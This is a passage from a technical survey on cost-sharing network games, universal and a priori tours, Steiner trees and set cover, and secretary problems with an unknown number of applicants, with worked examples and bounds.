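| d | d, c, b, a | 6 | 3.44 | 1.15 |
| b and d | a, b, c, d | 4 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

Each expected cost is the average cost of the worst equilibrium over all 16 sets of participants, including the empty set, which costs nothing. The expected optimum is exactly 3, and even the unlucky sample has an expected cost only about 15 percent above that, although it costs 50 percent more than the optimum when everyone connects.

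### Where the bound 2(α + 2) comes from

Let S be the set of customers who turn up, and let α be the approximation factor of the method that builds the sample tree, so the tree never costs more than α times the cheapest possible one. The proof compares everyone's bills with the cost of a tree made from the sample tree and the attachments of the customers in S.

Each customer could connect to the active customer ranked just ahead of them, or to the root if nobody is ahead. In equilibrium they therefore pay at most the distance to that point. A walk round the tree visits the active customers in the order of their ranking and crosses each link twice, so these distances add up to no more than twice the cost of the tree:

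C(S) ≤ 2 · (cost of the sample tree + cost of attaching the customers in S).

The expected cost of the sample tree is at most α times the expected optimum for R. Since R has the same distribution as S, this bound equals α · E[OPT(S)].

For the attachments, write D_v(R) for the distance from v to the nearest point of R other than v itself, or to the root if that is closer. Customer v needs an attachment only when v is active, so the expected cost of all attachments is at most the sum of p_v · E[D_v(R)] over all points v. The central step of the proof swaps the sample for the real customers:

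Σ p_v · E[D_v(R)] = Σ p_v · E[D_v(S)] = E[sum of D_v(S) over the customers v in S].

The first equality holds because R and S have the same distribution. The second holds because D_v(S) depends only on the customers other than v, whose presence is independent of v's. So a customer who turns up is, on average, as close to the sample as to the other real customers.

What remains is a sum over the real customers of the distance from each to its nearest neighbour. In the minimum spanning tree of the real customers and the root, every customer has a link leading towards the root, and that link is at least as long as the distance to the nearest neighbour. The sum is therefore at most the cost of the spanning tree, which is at most 2 · OPT(S). Putting the pieces together gives

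E[C(S)] ≤ 2 · (α + 2) · E[OPT(S)].

We can work out these quantities exactly in the five-point network. With the cheapest tree for every sample, the expected cost of the sample tree is 3 and the bound on the expected cost of the attachments is about 2.69. Doubling the sum gives about 11.4, or 3.8 times the expected optimum. The general formula gives a factor of 6 when every tree is the cheapest, so the general bound is loose on this network even before we look at what customers actually pay.

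A related algorithm shows how much of the bound comes from having to use a ranking. *Online Steiner Tree* (Kesselheim, 2020) presents a method from *Stochastic analyses for online combinatorial optimization problems* (Garg, Gupta and colleagues, 2008) for a planner who must connect customers as they arrive. The planner draws a sample, buys its minimum spanning tree in advance, and connects each newcomer to the nearest point already in the tree. The expected cost is at most 4 times the expected optimum. If the operator in the network game also uses a spanning tree for the sample, α is 2 and the bound is 8. The extra factor of 2 comes from the walk that turns the tree into a ranking, a step the operator needs because it can only publish a ranking and cannot buy the tree.

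### How far better trees could lower the bound

Finding the cheapest Steiner tree is computationally hard, so Christodoulou and Sgouritsa use an approximation algorithm by Byrka, Grandoni and colleagues (2010). The algorithm repeatedly solves a relaxed version of the problem and uses the solution to pick pieces of the tree at random. Its approximation factor is ln 4 plus an arbitrarily small amount, so it can be kept below 1.39. Using 1.39 as the factor gives 2 · (1.39 + 2) = 6.78.

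No better factor seems to have appeared since. *Steiner tree* (2026), an entry in an online list of open problems that its compiler last checked on 10 August 2026, still gives this factor as the best known and cites *The Bidirected Cut Relaxation for Steiner Tree* (Paschmanns and Traub, 2026) as confirmation. The entry also states that guaranteeing a factor below 96/95 is NP-hard.

A new record would not help the operator much. With perfect trees, α is 1 and the bound is 6, so better trees can lower the current bound by at most 0.78. A larger improvement would have to come from other parts of the argument, such as the doubling in the walk or the comparison between spanning trees and Steiner trees.

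The operator might also do better by drawing the sample differently. *Improved Guarantees for the A Priori TSP* (Blauth, Neuwohner and colleagues, 2023) studies this question for a single delivery tour fixed in advance, where the standard proof uses the same swap and also leads to a factor of α + 2. The swap requires the sampling probabilities to match the real ones, but matching them is not always best. If all customers are equally far from each other and from the depot, and each is very unlikely to need a visit, sampling only the depot is better, while on a ring, larger samples are better.

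Blauth and colleagues replace each probability p by 1 − (1 − p)^0.663, so when p is small, they include a customer about two-thirds as often as the customer appears. With a tour-building method whose factor is 1.5, this lowers the guarantee from 3.5 to below 3.1. The same adjustment might lower the network game's guarantee of 6.78, but their analysis does not automatically carry over because it depends on the order of customers along a best tour.

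### Replacing the random draw by a fixed one

The 6.78 is an average over both the operator's sample and the real customers. The ranking published from a particular sample may be worse than average, as in the five-point network. But costs can't be negative, so very bad rankings must be rare. By Markov's inequality, the published ranking has at most a 6.78/16 chance, or about 42 percent, of having a ratio above 16.

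An operator who knows the probabilities can choose R without randomness by using the method of conditional expectations. The operator goes through the points one at a time and decides whether each belongs in R. Before the decision about v, the expected cost is an average of the expected cost with v in R and the expected cost without it, weighted by p_v and 1 − p_v. At least one of the two is no higher than the average, so choosing the option with the lower expected cost never raises it. After the last point, the operator has a fixed set whose expected cost is no higher than that of the random draw.

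In principle this keeps the bound of 6.78, and with optimal Steiner trees it gives 6. So for any network and any known probabilities, some single ranking has an expected cost of at most 6 times the expected optimum. But to compare the two numbers, the operator would have to know the expected cost of an approximate Steiner tree over all the samples that are still possible, and there is no obvious way to calculate this quickly.

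Christodoulou and Sgouritsa therefore replace the true expectation with an estimate that is easy to update, which comes from a linear program for connected facility location. In that problem, a planner opens some facilities, connects them to the root with a tree and assigns every point to a facility. Here, the distance from each point v to its facility is weighted by p_v. The linear program allows fractional decisions, such as buying half a link, which makes it quick to solve.

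The best fractional solution costs at most 3 times the expected optimum. For each set S of real customers, one solution opens facilities at S and assigns every point to the nearest customer in S other than itself. Its tree costs OPT(S), and by the same swap as before, its assignments cost at most 2 · E[OPT(S)] on average. The best fractional solution costs no more than the average of these solutions over S.

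The operator can also use it to construct a fractional Steiner tree for any sample R, by adding each sampled point's fractional routes to its facilities. Each point's routes are included exactly when the point is in the sample, so the expected cost of the fractional tree is a simple sum that changes predictably each time the operator decides about another point. A standard algorithm by Goemans and Williamson then turns the fractional tree for the chosen set into a real one, at no more than twice the cost.

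The real tree contributes at most 2 · 3 = 6 and the attachments at most 2, and the walk doubles this total of 8 to give the bound of 16. Most of the gap between 6.78 and 16 is therefore due to the need to compute a solution quickly rather than to the lack of randomness. For the delivery tour, Blauth and colleagues get a deterministic guarantee below 5.9, compared with 8 in the original version, so it may well be possible to improve the 16 too.

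### Customers who arrive together

The proof multiplies p_v by the expected distance from v to the other customers, which is correct only if v's presence is independent of who else is present. Suppose a network has 100 districts of 50 customers each, and every month all the customers in one randomly chosen district connect and nobody else does. Customers in the same district live in a row, 1 apart, and each is 100 from the root. The districts are connected to each other only through the root.

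Every active customer has another active customer 1 away, so the distances D_v(S) add up to 50. But the sample comes from a different district 99 times out of 100, and each real customer is then 100 away from the nearest point on the sample tree. The expected cost of attaching them all is about 4,950. The swap treats this cost as equal to the sum of the distances, but it is about 99 times larger. Connecting the real customers to the root costs only 149, so the bound on their bills is useless.

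Their actual bills may be far lower, since customers can still share a path to the root. But the protocol has attached each customer separately to the root, and the walk may visit them in any order. If each district also has nested direct links like those on the nine-point line, and the root is about as far away as the district is long, the walk can visit customers in the order that makes the greedy algorithm fail. With k customers in a district, the ratio then grows with log k. An operator who noticed the pattern would avoid the problem by visiting each district from one end to the other, but the protocol does not require this.

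*Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Environments* (Sgouritsa, 2017) states the 2(α + 2) bound for a more general model, in which the players' locations come from a given distribution. It introduces independent activation of points only for the deterministic version. But its proof of the bound treats the presence of a customer at v as independent of the distance D_v(S), and the district example shows that this independence does not hold for every joint distribution of locations.

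The proof is simple to repair when the players choose their locations independently of each other. We can leave one player's draw out of the sample, instead of the point v, and compare that player's real location with the sampled locations of all the others. Kesselheim proves the swap in a similar way for a fixed number of arrivals, all drawn from one distribution. He draws one batch of customers, picks one of them uniformly at random to be the newcomer, and treats the rest as the sample. The newcomer's expected connection cost is therefore at most an equal share of the cost of the batch's spanning tree.

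Dependence over time is less of a problem, because the proof only compares whether v is active next month with where the other customers were last month. The bound still holds if customers usually stay with the operator from one month to the next, as long as different customers decide independently and the probabilities stay the same. Old customer lists can therefore serve as samples even though they are not independent of next month's customers, unless whole streets or companies sign up and leave together.

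It is a separate question whether a cleverer ranking could achieve a constant factor for every correlated distribution. By the minimax theorem for two-player games, such a constant exists exactly when the operator can choose a ranking at random so that the expected cost for every set of customers is within the same factor of the optimum. The hypercube theorem does not answer this question, because it shows only that each fixed rule has some bad set.

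### Good averages and bad months

Even when every assumption holds, the ratio of expected costs can be bounded by a constant while the ratio in months with a low optimal cost is much worse. Suppose the nine-point line has all eight of its customers every month, and the root also serves a distant customer who is active half the time and whose only link costs 1,000. Under the bad ranking, the line costs 20 instead of 8. The expected total is 520 against an expected optimum of 508, a ratio of 1.02. But in every month without the distant customer, the ratio is 2.5.

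Likewise, a set of customers that occurs once in a million months can cost ten times its optimum and add almost nothing to the average, unless it is also extremely expensive. But the rankings in this section are all ordered protocols, so the greedy bound limits the ratio of cost to optimum for every set of customers, regardless of how the operator chose the ranking.

Combining the two theorems suggests that a single ranking can have both kinds of guarantee. If the operator has the right probabilities, the sampling protocol's ratio of expectations is at most 6.78 on average over its draws, and the deterministic version's is at most 16. If the probabilities are wrong, or the customers arrive in correlated groups, these constants no longer apply, but the ratio for any set of customers still grows no faster than log k. By the hypercube theorem, no billing rule can guarantee slower growth on every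 network. The operator can therefore tune a ranking to a forecast of who will connect without worsening the worst-case growth rate.

This protection comes from using a ranking. An operator who tuned another billing rule to the same probabilities would not have it. Equal splitting, for example, might do well on the expected sets of customers but still cost k times the optimum on an unexpected one.

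The greedy bound holds for any ranking. It is below 6.78 when at most 43 customers are active, and it doesn't reach 16 until about 4,500 are. Below these sizes, the average-case theorems guarantee nothing that an arbitrary ranking would not, although a ranking based on a sample may still perform much better in practice because the proofs are loose.

On outerplanar networks, an operator who is not very sure of the probabilities would probably do better to ignore them. The ranking that follows the outer boundary has a ratio of at most 8 for every set of customers, and so for every distribution, correlated or not. The sampling protocol lowers the proven bound on the average ratio to 6.78, but its proven worst-case bound on these networks is logarithmic rather than constant.

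## Tours, trees and covers fixed before the requests are known

Even when planners choose the routes and customers have no decisions to make, the planners may have to fix a plan before knowing who will need it. *Universal Approximations for TSP, Steiner Tree, and Set Cover* (Jia, Lin and colleagues, 2009) introduced a general framework for such plans, starting with the example of a courier who delivers to different addresses every day.

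The courier could keep a master tour, a fixed order of all the addresses in the city, and skip those with no delivery that day. A company whose headquarters holds conference calls with changing groups of stores could keep a master tree, a set of links that connects every store to headquarters without loops. For each call, it would use only the branches that lead to the stores taking part. Jia and colleagues call these plans universal and score them by the worst-case ratio.

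A master tree needs a fixed root, such as the headquarters. Suppose n stores form a ring of links that cost 1 each. A tree must omit one link, and the two stores which that link joined are then n − 1 links apart instead of 1. If headquarters takes part in every call, the company can omit a link opposite headquarters, and the ratio never exceeds 2.

### Building one plan from clusters

To build a plan, Jia and colleagues group nearby points into clusters and pick a leader in each. They then group the leaders into larger clusters, and repeat this until one leader is left. Linking every point to its leader gives a tree, and walking round this tree gives the master tour. For the master tree, they first sort the points into bands by distance from the root, and then build a separate tree for each band. Each band reaches twice as far as the one before.

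The clusters must be sparse, which means that at scale r, no cluster is wider than σr and no circle of radius r touches more than I clusters. In the plane, square cells slightly wider than the circle are enough, because the circle can touch at most four of them. Sparsity limits the wasted distance at each scale. If a set of customers includes many points that are far apart, every tour must cover the distance between them, and the master tree uses only a limited number of links for each of these points. Adding up the bounds for all scales gives a ratio of order σ²·I·log_σ n, where n is the number of points.

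In the plane, σ and I are constants, so the ratio is of order log n. For general distances, the best clusters they could construct have σ and I of order log n, so the ratio is of order log⁴ n / log log n. Gupta, Hajiaghayi and Räcke later lowered this to log² n. A planner who chooses the plan at random can achieve an expected ratio of order log n for every set of customers, as long as the adversary picks the set without seeing which plan was chosen.

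These results assume that the planner can link any two points directly, at a cost equal to the distance between them. The problem is harder when the planner can use only the links of an existing network. *One Tree to Rule Them All* (Busch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proved that every network contains a master tree with a ratio of order log⁷ n. The previous bound was 2 to a power of order √(log n), which grows faster than any power of log n. The improvement matters more for theory than for practice. Connecting every customer by a shortest path already guarantees a ratio no larger than the number of customers. With base-2 logarithms and constants ignored, log⁷ n is larger than n until n reaches about 80 billion.

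Nobody seems to have improved the two general bounds since, but bounds for networks with a simple structure have improved. *Optimal Padded Decomposition For Bounded Treewidth Graphs* (Filtser, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) obtains log n times a power of the treewidth, which measures how far a network is from being a tree. *On Sparse Covers of Minor Free Graphs, Low Dimensional Metric Embeddings* (Filtser, 2024) considers networks that cannot be reduced, by deleting and contracting links, to r points that are all linked to each other. It obtains a ratio of order r⁴·log n for a master tour on these networks, where earlier bounds grew exponentially with r. The case r = 5 includes every network that can be drawn without crossings.

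### Why the logarithm is unavoidable

A planner with a master tree can also serve customers who arrive one at a time, by adding each new customer's branch of the tree. Imase and Waxman's logarithmic lower bound for such arrivals therefore applies to master trees as well. No similar argument was available for tours, but Bhalgat, Chakrabarty and Khanna (2010), in *Optimal Lower Bounds for Universal and Differentially Private Steiner Trees and TSPs*, proved a lower bound of order log n for both problems, even for plans drawn at random. Gorodezky and colleagues independently proved the bound for tours.

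For trees, the proof uses a network in which every point has the same small number of links, every loop contains at least order log n links, and no two points are more than order log n links apart. The customers are the points on a random walk of order log n steps. Connecting them along the walk, and then to the root, takes order log n links. But the planner has fixed a path from each point to the root, and a random walk often leaves these paths. Each time it does, the planned paths of two neighbouring customers separate and meet again later, which closes a loop. Because every loop is long, the plan uses order log n links for a large share of the customers, or order log² n in total.

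The number of customers in this example, k, is of order log n, so the ratio is proportional to k. In terms of k, therefore, no master tree can guarantee more than a constant-factor improvement over connecting each customer by a shortest path.

A ranking does much better than a master tree on the same networks. Under an ordered protocol, the ratio is at most about 2 ln k whichever customers turn up, so here it is of order log log n. The operator gains in this case from letting customers choose, because they know who else is present and can connect to somebody nearby, while a master tree fixes each customer's path in advance.

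Bhalgat and colleagues extend the lower bound to planners who know who the customers are but must not reveal whether any particular person is among them. Such a planner draws the plan at random, and adding or removing one customer must change the probabilities only slightly, a condition called differential privacy. A universal plan satisfies this condition fully because it doesn't depend on the customers at all. They prove that weaker privacy requirements still make the plan worse by a factor of order log n.

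This argument does not cover tours in the plane, whose exact ratio is still unknown. Platzman and Bartholdi proposed sorting stops by their position along a space-filling curve, which passes through every point of a square. They proved that the ratio is at most of order log n for n stops, and conjectured that it was constant. Bertsimas and Grigni disproved this and conjectured that no order of the square can achieve a ratio that grows more slowly than log n. Kravaris (2024), in *Lower Bounds for the Universal TSP on the Plane*, proved that every order has a ratio of at least order √(log n / log log n). The previous lower bound had a sixth root in place of the square root. For a million stops, ignoring constants, the old lower bound gives 1.3, the new one 2.1, and the upper bound 20.

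Kravaris looks for backtracks, places where the order puts a point before everything in two strips on either side of it. If every small square contains a backtrack, an adversary can choose stops near a single line so that the tour repeatedly doubles back, at many scales. If some square contains no backtrack, it contains a long chain of points that moves slowly outwards from the centre, each point coming earlier in the order than the one before it. The chain must jump between two line segments many times, and the master tour zig-zags with it, whereas a good route through these stops would finish one segment before starting the other.

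Christodoulou and Sgouritsa found an order for visiting the points of the n × n grid whose ratio is at most of order log n / log log n for every set of stops. This refutes a stronger version of the conjecture, which bounds the ratio in terms of the size of the whole grid, but not the version that uses the number of stops.

### The same plans with random customers

Under independent activation, constant factors are possible for both trees and tours. The sampling protocol uses a tree only to rank customers, but a planner can build that tree and use it as a master tree. The sample-swapping proof then shows that the part the real customers use costs on average at most α + 2 times the expected optimum, where α is the approximation factor for Steiner trees. The best known α gives a bound of 3.39. This bound holds on every network, including those where the best proven worst-case ratio is of order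 log⁷ n.

Karger and Minkoff had already obtained a constant-factor approximation for a version of the problem called maybecast. Each potential customer v needs a connection with probability p_v, and the planner fixes a path from each of them to the root. If a group of customers shares a link, the planner pays for it only when at least one of them is active, which has probability 1 − ∏(1 − p_v). This expression is awkward to optimise, but it can be replaced with min(1, Σp_v). *When the Optimum is also Blind* (Adamczyk, Grandoni and colleagues, 2018) sets out that the true probability is always between 63 percent (1 − 1/e) and 100 percent of this simpler expression. For example, if 20 customers each have a 5 percent chance of being active, the sum is 1 and the true probability is 0.64.

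The planner can then treat each link as something to rent or buy. If a link costs c_e, renting it for one customer v costs p_v·c_e, while buying it for everybody costs c_e. Buying is cheaper only where many customers are likely to need the link.

For tours, the current approximation factors are 3.1 for a randomised method and 5.9 for a deterministic one, both from Blauth and colleagues. Shmoys and Talwar began with 4 and 8 respectively, and van Zuylen lowered the deterministic factor to 6.5, according to *Approximating Asymmetric A Priori TSP beyond the Adaptivity Gap* (Christalla, Puhlmann and Traub, 2025). Many of the earlier proofs compare the tour with the best tour in hindsight, while Blauth and colleagues compare it with the best fixed tour. Christalla and colleagues call the largest possible ratio between these two benchmarks the adaptivity gap. The gap is at most 3 when distances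 are the same in both directions.

The gap is far larger when distances depend on direction, as with one-way streets. Even if locations are activated independently and the planner knows every probability, the best fixed tour can be worse than the best tour chosen once the requests are known by a factor of at least order n^(1/4) / log n, though never by more than order √n. Christalla and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a tour within a factor of order log⁸ n of the best fixed tour, but it takes n^(O(log n)) steps, which grows faster than any polynomial.

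Their method uses the probability that the courier goes straight from one address to the one Δ places later on the tour. If each address is active independently with probability δ, this probability is δ²(1 − δ)^(Δ−1), because both addresses must be active and the Δ − 1 addresses between them inactive. The expected length of the tour therefore depends on the distances between addresses up to about 1/δ places apart, not only between neighbours.

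### Assigning customers to service centres

The gap between the two models is much larger in covering problems. Suppose a planner has m possible service centres, each with an opening cost and a list of customers it can serve. The planner assigns each of n potential customers to one centre before knowing who will turn up, and then has to open every centre that has been assigned a customer who does. Computer scientists call this universal set cover.

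Jia and colleagues give an example of how an adversary can exploit a fixed assignment. There are 100 customers in a 10 × 10 grid, with one centre for each row and one for each column. Each centre costs 1 to open, and each customer can use either their row's centre or their column's. The planner assigns each customer to one of these two centres in advance, so each customer is left off the other centre's list. The 20 lists are therefore missing 100 customers in total, an average of 5 each, and some centre's list must be missing at least five. If it is a row centre, those five customers are assigned to five different column centres. An adversary who activates exactly those five makes the planner open five centres when one would do.

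The best possible worst-case ratio for this grid is 6. If six or more of a centre's ten customers are assigned elsewhere, the adversary can force a ratio of at least 6. Otherwise, exactly five of every centre's customers are assigned elsewhere, and activating all ten customers of any centre makes the planner open that centre and five others, which again gives a ratio of 6. Assigning customers in a chequerboard pattern achieves this ratio. On larger square grids, the best ratio grows in proportion to √n.

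Random customers are much easier to serve. Suppose each customer is active independently with the same probability, and the planner assigns everyone to their row's centre. If R rows have active customers, the planner opens R centres. If we pick one active customer at random from each of those rows, their columns are random and independent, so on average they fall in 10·(1 − 0.9^R) different columns. No centre can serve two customers who differ in both row and column, so even a planner with hindsight needs at least that many centres on average. That is at least 0.65R, so the planner's expected cost is at most 1.54 times the expected optimum, whatever the activation probability.

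The general theorems show the same contrast. Jia and colleagues guarantee a worst-case ratio of at most √(2n) when all centres cost the same, and of order √(n log n) when they don't. Their algorithm repeatedly picks the centre with the lowest ratio of cost to the square root of the number of unassigned customers it could serve. For the stochastic model, *Set Covering with Our Eyes Closed*, by Grandoni, Gupta and colleagues, gives an assignment whose expected cost is within a factor of order log(mn) of the expected hindsight optimum. In the paper's main model, the customers are k independent draws from a known distribution, but the result extends to independent activation.

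When all centres cost the same, the ordinary greedy algorithm is enough. It repeatedly picks the centre that can serve the most unassigned customers. To see why this works, suppose every customer is equally likely in each of the k draws, and let μ be the expected number of centres that a planner with hindsight would open. With probability at least one half, the planner needs at most 2μ centres, and there are at most (2m)^(2μ) ways to choose that many. Suppose every such choice left more than a fraction δ = 3μ·ln(2m)/k of the potential customers unserved. Then the chance that a particular choice serves all k customers drawn would be below e^(−δk) = (2m)^(−3μ). Summed over all the choices, this is less than one half, which contradicts the planner's probability of at least one half.

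Some set of 2μ centres can therefore serve all but a small fraction of the potential customers, and the greedy algorithm serves as many with order μ·log n centres. On average, at most δk = 3μ·ln(2m) of the remaining customers turn up, and each adds at most one more centre. The argument requires customers to be drawn independently, because correlated customers could all come from the unserved fraction.

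When opening costs differ, a planner who knows exactly how likely each customer is relative to the others can still do badly without knowing k, the number of draws. Suppose 100 customers can share one centre that costs 10, or each use a private centre that costs 1. If one customer turns up, a private centre costs a tenth as much as the shared one. With 100 draws, about 63 different customers turn up, and sharing costs less than a sixth as much as private centres. Any assignment fixed in advance has an expected cost at least about 4.7 times that of the best assignment in one of these two cases. For n customers, this ratio is of order √n.

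### Comparing a plan with the best fixed plan

Hindsight can be an unfair benchmark even when the planner knows the full distribution. Grandoni and colleagues give an example in which all centres cost the same. There are 10,000 potential customers and a separate centre for every possible group of 100, and 50 customers arrive as independent, uniformly random draws. A planner with hindsight opens one centre that serves all of them. Even the best fixed plan, which divides the customers into 100 blocks of 100, opens about 39.5 centres on average, so a ratio of 39.5 would not be evidence of poor planning.

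Adamczyk and colleagues therefore compare a plan with the best plan anyone could fix in advance, knowing the same distribution. They find an assignment within a factor of H_n = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n of that best plan, which is about 5.2 for 100 customers. This matches the standard guarantee for ordinary set cover, where the planner knows who will turn up. Their guarantee also holds for correlated customers, provided the planner can calculate the chance that at least one member of any given group is active.

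Write g(B) for this chance, where B is a group of customers. If exactly the customers in B are assigned to centre S, which costs c(S), then S contributes c(S)·g(B) to the expected cost. For every centre S and every group B that it could serve, Adamczyk and colleagues introduce a variable y(S, B), equal to 1 if the plan assigns exactly that group to that centre and 0 otherwise. The problem is then to minimise

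Σ c(S) · g(B) · y(S, B),

summed over all such pairs, while making sure that every customer belongs to at least one chosen group. The correlations enter only through g. If two customers are each active with probability 0.1, then g is 0.1 for the pair when they always turn up together, 0.19 when they are independent and 0.2 when they never turn up together. The program therefore tends to put customers who turn up together in the same centre.

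There are far too many groups to list, but g is submodular, and there are fast algorithms for minimising submodular functions. Submodular means that adding a customer to a group raises g by no more than adding the same customer to a smaller group inside it. This holds for any distribution, because a newcomer changes the outcome only on days when nobody else in the group is active, and enlarging the group never adds such days.

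Adamczyk and colleagues use these algorithms to solve a relaxed version of the program that allows fractional assignments. They give each customer u a price α_u and look for a group whose total price exceeds c(S)·g(B) by minimising c(S)·g(B) minus the sum of the prices, which is again submodular. Rounding the fractional solution at random then gives a plan within a factor of order log n. To reach H_n exactly, they instead use a greedy method that repeatedly picks the centre and group with the lowest expected cost per customer, c(S)·g(B)/|B|, which they also find by submodular minimisation.

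When each customer can use only two centres, as in the grid, the factor falls to 2. The results for some other problems require independent activation, such as the factor of 6.33 when the objective also counts each customer's distance to their centre.

How easily the planner can calculate g depends on how the distribution is given. In the scenario model, the planner has a list of every possible set with its probability, and in the independent-activation model, a probability for each customer. In both cases g is easy to calculate. In the oracle model, the planner can only draw samples and has to estimate g from them. If all centres cost the same, a polynomial number of samples is enough, although the proven number is large. For the grid, estimating the cost of every assignment to within 50 percent takes about 740,000 samples by the paper's formula, whereas the master tree for independent customers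 needed only one sample.

If costs differ widely, no polynomial-time algorithm in the oracle model can guarantee better than order √n, even against the best fixed plan. Adamczyk and colleagues prove this by hiding an expensive event where samples are unlikely to find it. Suppose that nearly every day costs 1 to serve, but one day in a million brings either a single customer or 100 of them. They can share a centre that costs a trillion or use private centres that cost 100 billion each. A planner with a thousand samples will almost certainly never see such a day, and has to guess which kind it will be. A wrong guess costs ten times too much, and splitting the customers between the two options still risks a factor of nearly 6. These rare days are so expensive that they dominate the average. Someone who knew the distribution would choose the right option, so an adversary can still exploit the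 part of the distribution that the planner can't see.

### How much of the gap comes from the adversary

The table compares the bounds for each problem. "Order" means up to a constant factor, and n is the number of potential customers or addresses.

| Problem | Any set of customers, compared with hindsight | Independent customers, compared with hindsight | Known distribution, compared with the best fixed plan |
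|---|---|---|---|
| Tour, same distance both ways | Order log² n, or log n if drawn at random; at least order log n | At most 3 for the best tour | 3.1, independent customers |
| Tour with one-way distances | At least order n^(1/4) / log n | Between order n^(1/4) / log n and order √n | Order log⁸ n, independent customers, slow algorithm |
| Tree, any direct link allowed | Order log² n, or log n if drawn at random; at least order log n | 3.39 | 3.39, independent customers |
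| Tree, existing links only | Order log⁷ n; at least order log n | 3.39 | 3.39, independent customers |
| Set cover | Order √(n log n); at least order √n | Order log(mn), if the expected number of customers is known | H_n, including correlated customers |

Moving from the first column of results to the second removes both the adversary and any correlation between customers. The 10 × 10 grid is small enough to separate these two effects exactly.

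| Who turns up in the grid | Best achievable ratio to hindsight |
|---|---|
| Any set, chosen by an adversary who sees the assignment | 6 |
| Any set, chosen before the planner draws an assignment at random | 5.5 |
| All ten customers of one centre, which is picked at random | 5.5 |
| Each customer independently, with equal probability | At most 1.54 |

In the second case, the planner tosses a coin to decide whether to assign everyone by row or by column. If the ten customers of one centre turn up, the planner opens either one centre or ten, an average of 5.5. In the third case, the planner knows the distribution and faces no adversary. But any assignment that suits the rows is bad for the columns, and the best average is still 5.5.

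The two values agree, as the minimax theorem requires, because no distribution of customers is worse for the planner than this one. In the grid, an adversary who can see the assignment raises the value only from 5.5 to 6. Making the customers independent lowers it from 5.5 to 1.54.

The same is true of the lower bound for master trees. Even if the planner knows the full distribution of the random walk in that proof, the loss is of order log n, because neighbours on the walk appear together. No constant factor therefore holds for all correlated distributions, which settles for master trees the question that remained open for rankings. With independent customers on the same network, the ratio is at most 3.39.

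But independence does not always help. The 10,000 customers with a centre for every group of 100 are drawn independently, and so are the addresses on one-way streets, but in both cases the best fixed plan is far worse than the best plan chosen in hindsight. All of that gap comes from using hindsight as the benchmark, so a planner has little to gain from a better fixed plan and would do better to find out who is coming before committing to one.

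## Participants who arrive one at a time in unknown number

A decision-maker who can't find out in advance who will arrive may still be able to decide about each person on arrival. An employer interviews applicants, a seller quotes a price to each passing buyer, and an advertiser bids for page views as they load. Each decision is final, but later ones can draw on what earlier arrivals revealed. Theorists have good rules for such problems when the decision-maker knows the horizon, which is the total number of arrivals. Some of these rules lose their guarantees completely when the horizon is unknown.

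### Hiring the best applicant

In the secretary problem, an employer wants to hire the best of n applicants. The employer can rank the applicants interviewed so far, but must hire or reject each one before seeing the next. Gupta and Singla (2020), in *Random-Order Models*, show why the applicants have to come in random order. An adversary who controls the order can send a series of applicants who are each vastly better than the one before, and then, from a randomly chosen point on, send only worthless ones. The employer has to guess when the improvement will stop, and has at most a 1/n chance of hiring the best applicant.

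When the order is random, only a record, meaning an applicant better than everyone before them, is worth hiring. If the i-th applicant is a record, they are the best of all n with probability i/n, which rises with i. The chance of finding the best applicant among those still to come never rises. The employer should therefore reject the first m applicants, for some m, and hire the first record after that.

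This rule succeeds if the best applicant comes at some position t later than m, and the best of the t − 1 applicants before them was among the first m. The best applicant is at position t with probability 1/n, and the second condition then holds with probability m/(t − 1). Adding up over t gives

P(success) = (m/n) · [1/m + 1/(m + 1) + … + 1/(n − 1)] ≈ x · ln(1/x), where x = m/n.

The last expression is largest at x = 1/e, about 37 percent, where it also equals 1/e. With 100 applicants, the employer rejects the first 37 and has a 37.1 percent chance of hiring the best of the 100.

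Suppose an employer expects 100 applicants, so she rejects the first 37 and then hires the next one who is better than all of them. If only 37 apply, she hires nobody. If 1,000 apply, she hires the best with a probability of only 12 percent, because she usually hires somebody long before the best applicant arrives.

### Why an unknown number removes the guarantee

Suppose the employer knows only that the number of applicants, N, is at most n. *Secretary Problems with Random Number of Candidates* (Zhang and Jaillet, 2023) uses a distribution of N that Abdel-Hamid, Bather and Trustrum constructed in 1982. Let H_n = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. Then N equals i with probability 1/((i + 1)·H_n) for each i from 1 to n − 1, and equals n with probability 1/H_n.

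Under this distribution, the i-th applicant arrives and is the best overall with probability 1/(i·H_n). An applicant at position i is a record, meaning better than everyone before them, with probability 1/i. So if the employer plans to hire a record at position i, the plan succeeds with probability 1/H_n for every i, allowing for the chance that fewer than i applicants come. No rule can therefore do better than 1/H_n on average, even if the employer knows the distribution, and hiring the first applicant is as good as any other rule.

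A rule that did better than 1/H_n for every possible N would also do better on average, so no such rule exists. The limit is 19.3 percent when n is 100 and 6.9 percent when n is a million. It approaches zero as n grows, so an employer with no upper bound on N has no positive guarantee.

An employer who has an upper limit n on the number of applicants can come close to this bound by randomising. Let c = 1/(1 + H_(n−1)), and suppose the employer hires a record at position i with probability c/(1 − c·H_(i−1)). The employer then hires the i-th applicant with probability c/i, if that many come. A record at position i is the best of N applicants with probability i/N, so each of the N positions adds c/N to the probability of hiring the best applicant. That probability is therefore c for every N up to n, and c is 16.2 percent when n = 100.

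This guarantee assumes that N doesn't depend on what the employer does. Zhang and Jaillet also consider an adversary who watches the interviews and decides when to stop them. Suppose the upper limit is 100 applicants. The adversary first sends ten. If the employer has hired one of them, the adversary sends the other 90, and the probability that the best of the 100 was among the first ten is 10 percent. If the employer has hired no one, the adversary stops after the eleventh applicant, who is the best so far with probability 1/11. With an upper limit of n, the employer's chance of hiring the best applicant is at most 1/√n.

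The same difficulty arises in problems that contain the secretary problem as a special case. *Degree-Parameterized Analysis of Sampling-Based Online Matching* (Xu, 2026) studies a platform that assigns workers to tasks as the workers arrive in random order. A platform that knows the number of workers can get 1/e of the best total value in expectation, but without that number no rule has a useful guarantee.

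### What a known distribution restores

For many common distributions of N, including the uniform, Poisson and geometric, an employer who knows the distribution should still use a single switching point, and the chance of success stays well above zero however large N is expected to be. For other distributions, Presman and Sonin found in the 1970s that the employer may have to switch between hiring and rejecting many times.

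Suppose the number of applicants is either 100 or 1,000, each with probability one half, and the employer wants to hire the best one. Call an applicant a record if they are better than everyone before them. The best rule rejects the first 51 applicants and hires the first record from the 52nd to the 100th. If a 101st applicant arrives, the employer knows that there will be 1,000, so the rule rejects everyone up to the 368th and hires the next record. This rule hires the best applicant with probability 28.4 percent. The best rule with a single switching point rejects the first 45 applicants, hires the next record, and succeeds with probability 25.1 percent.

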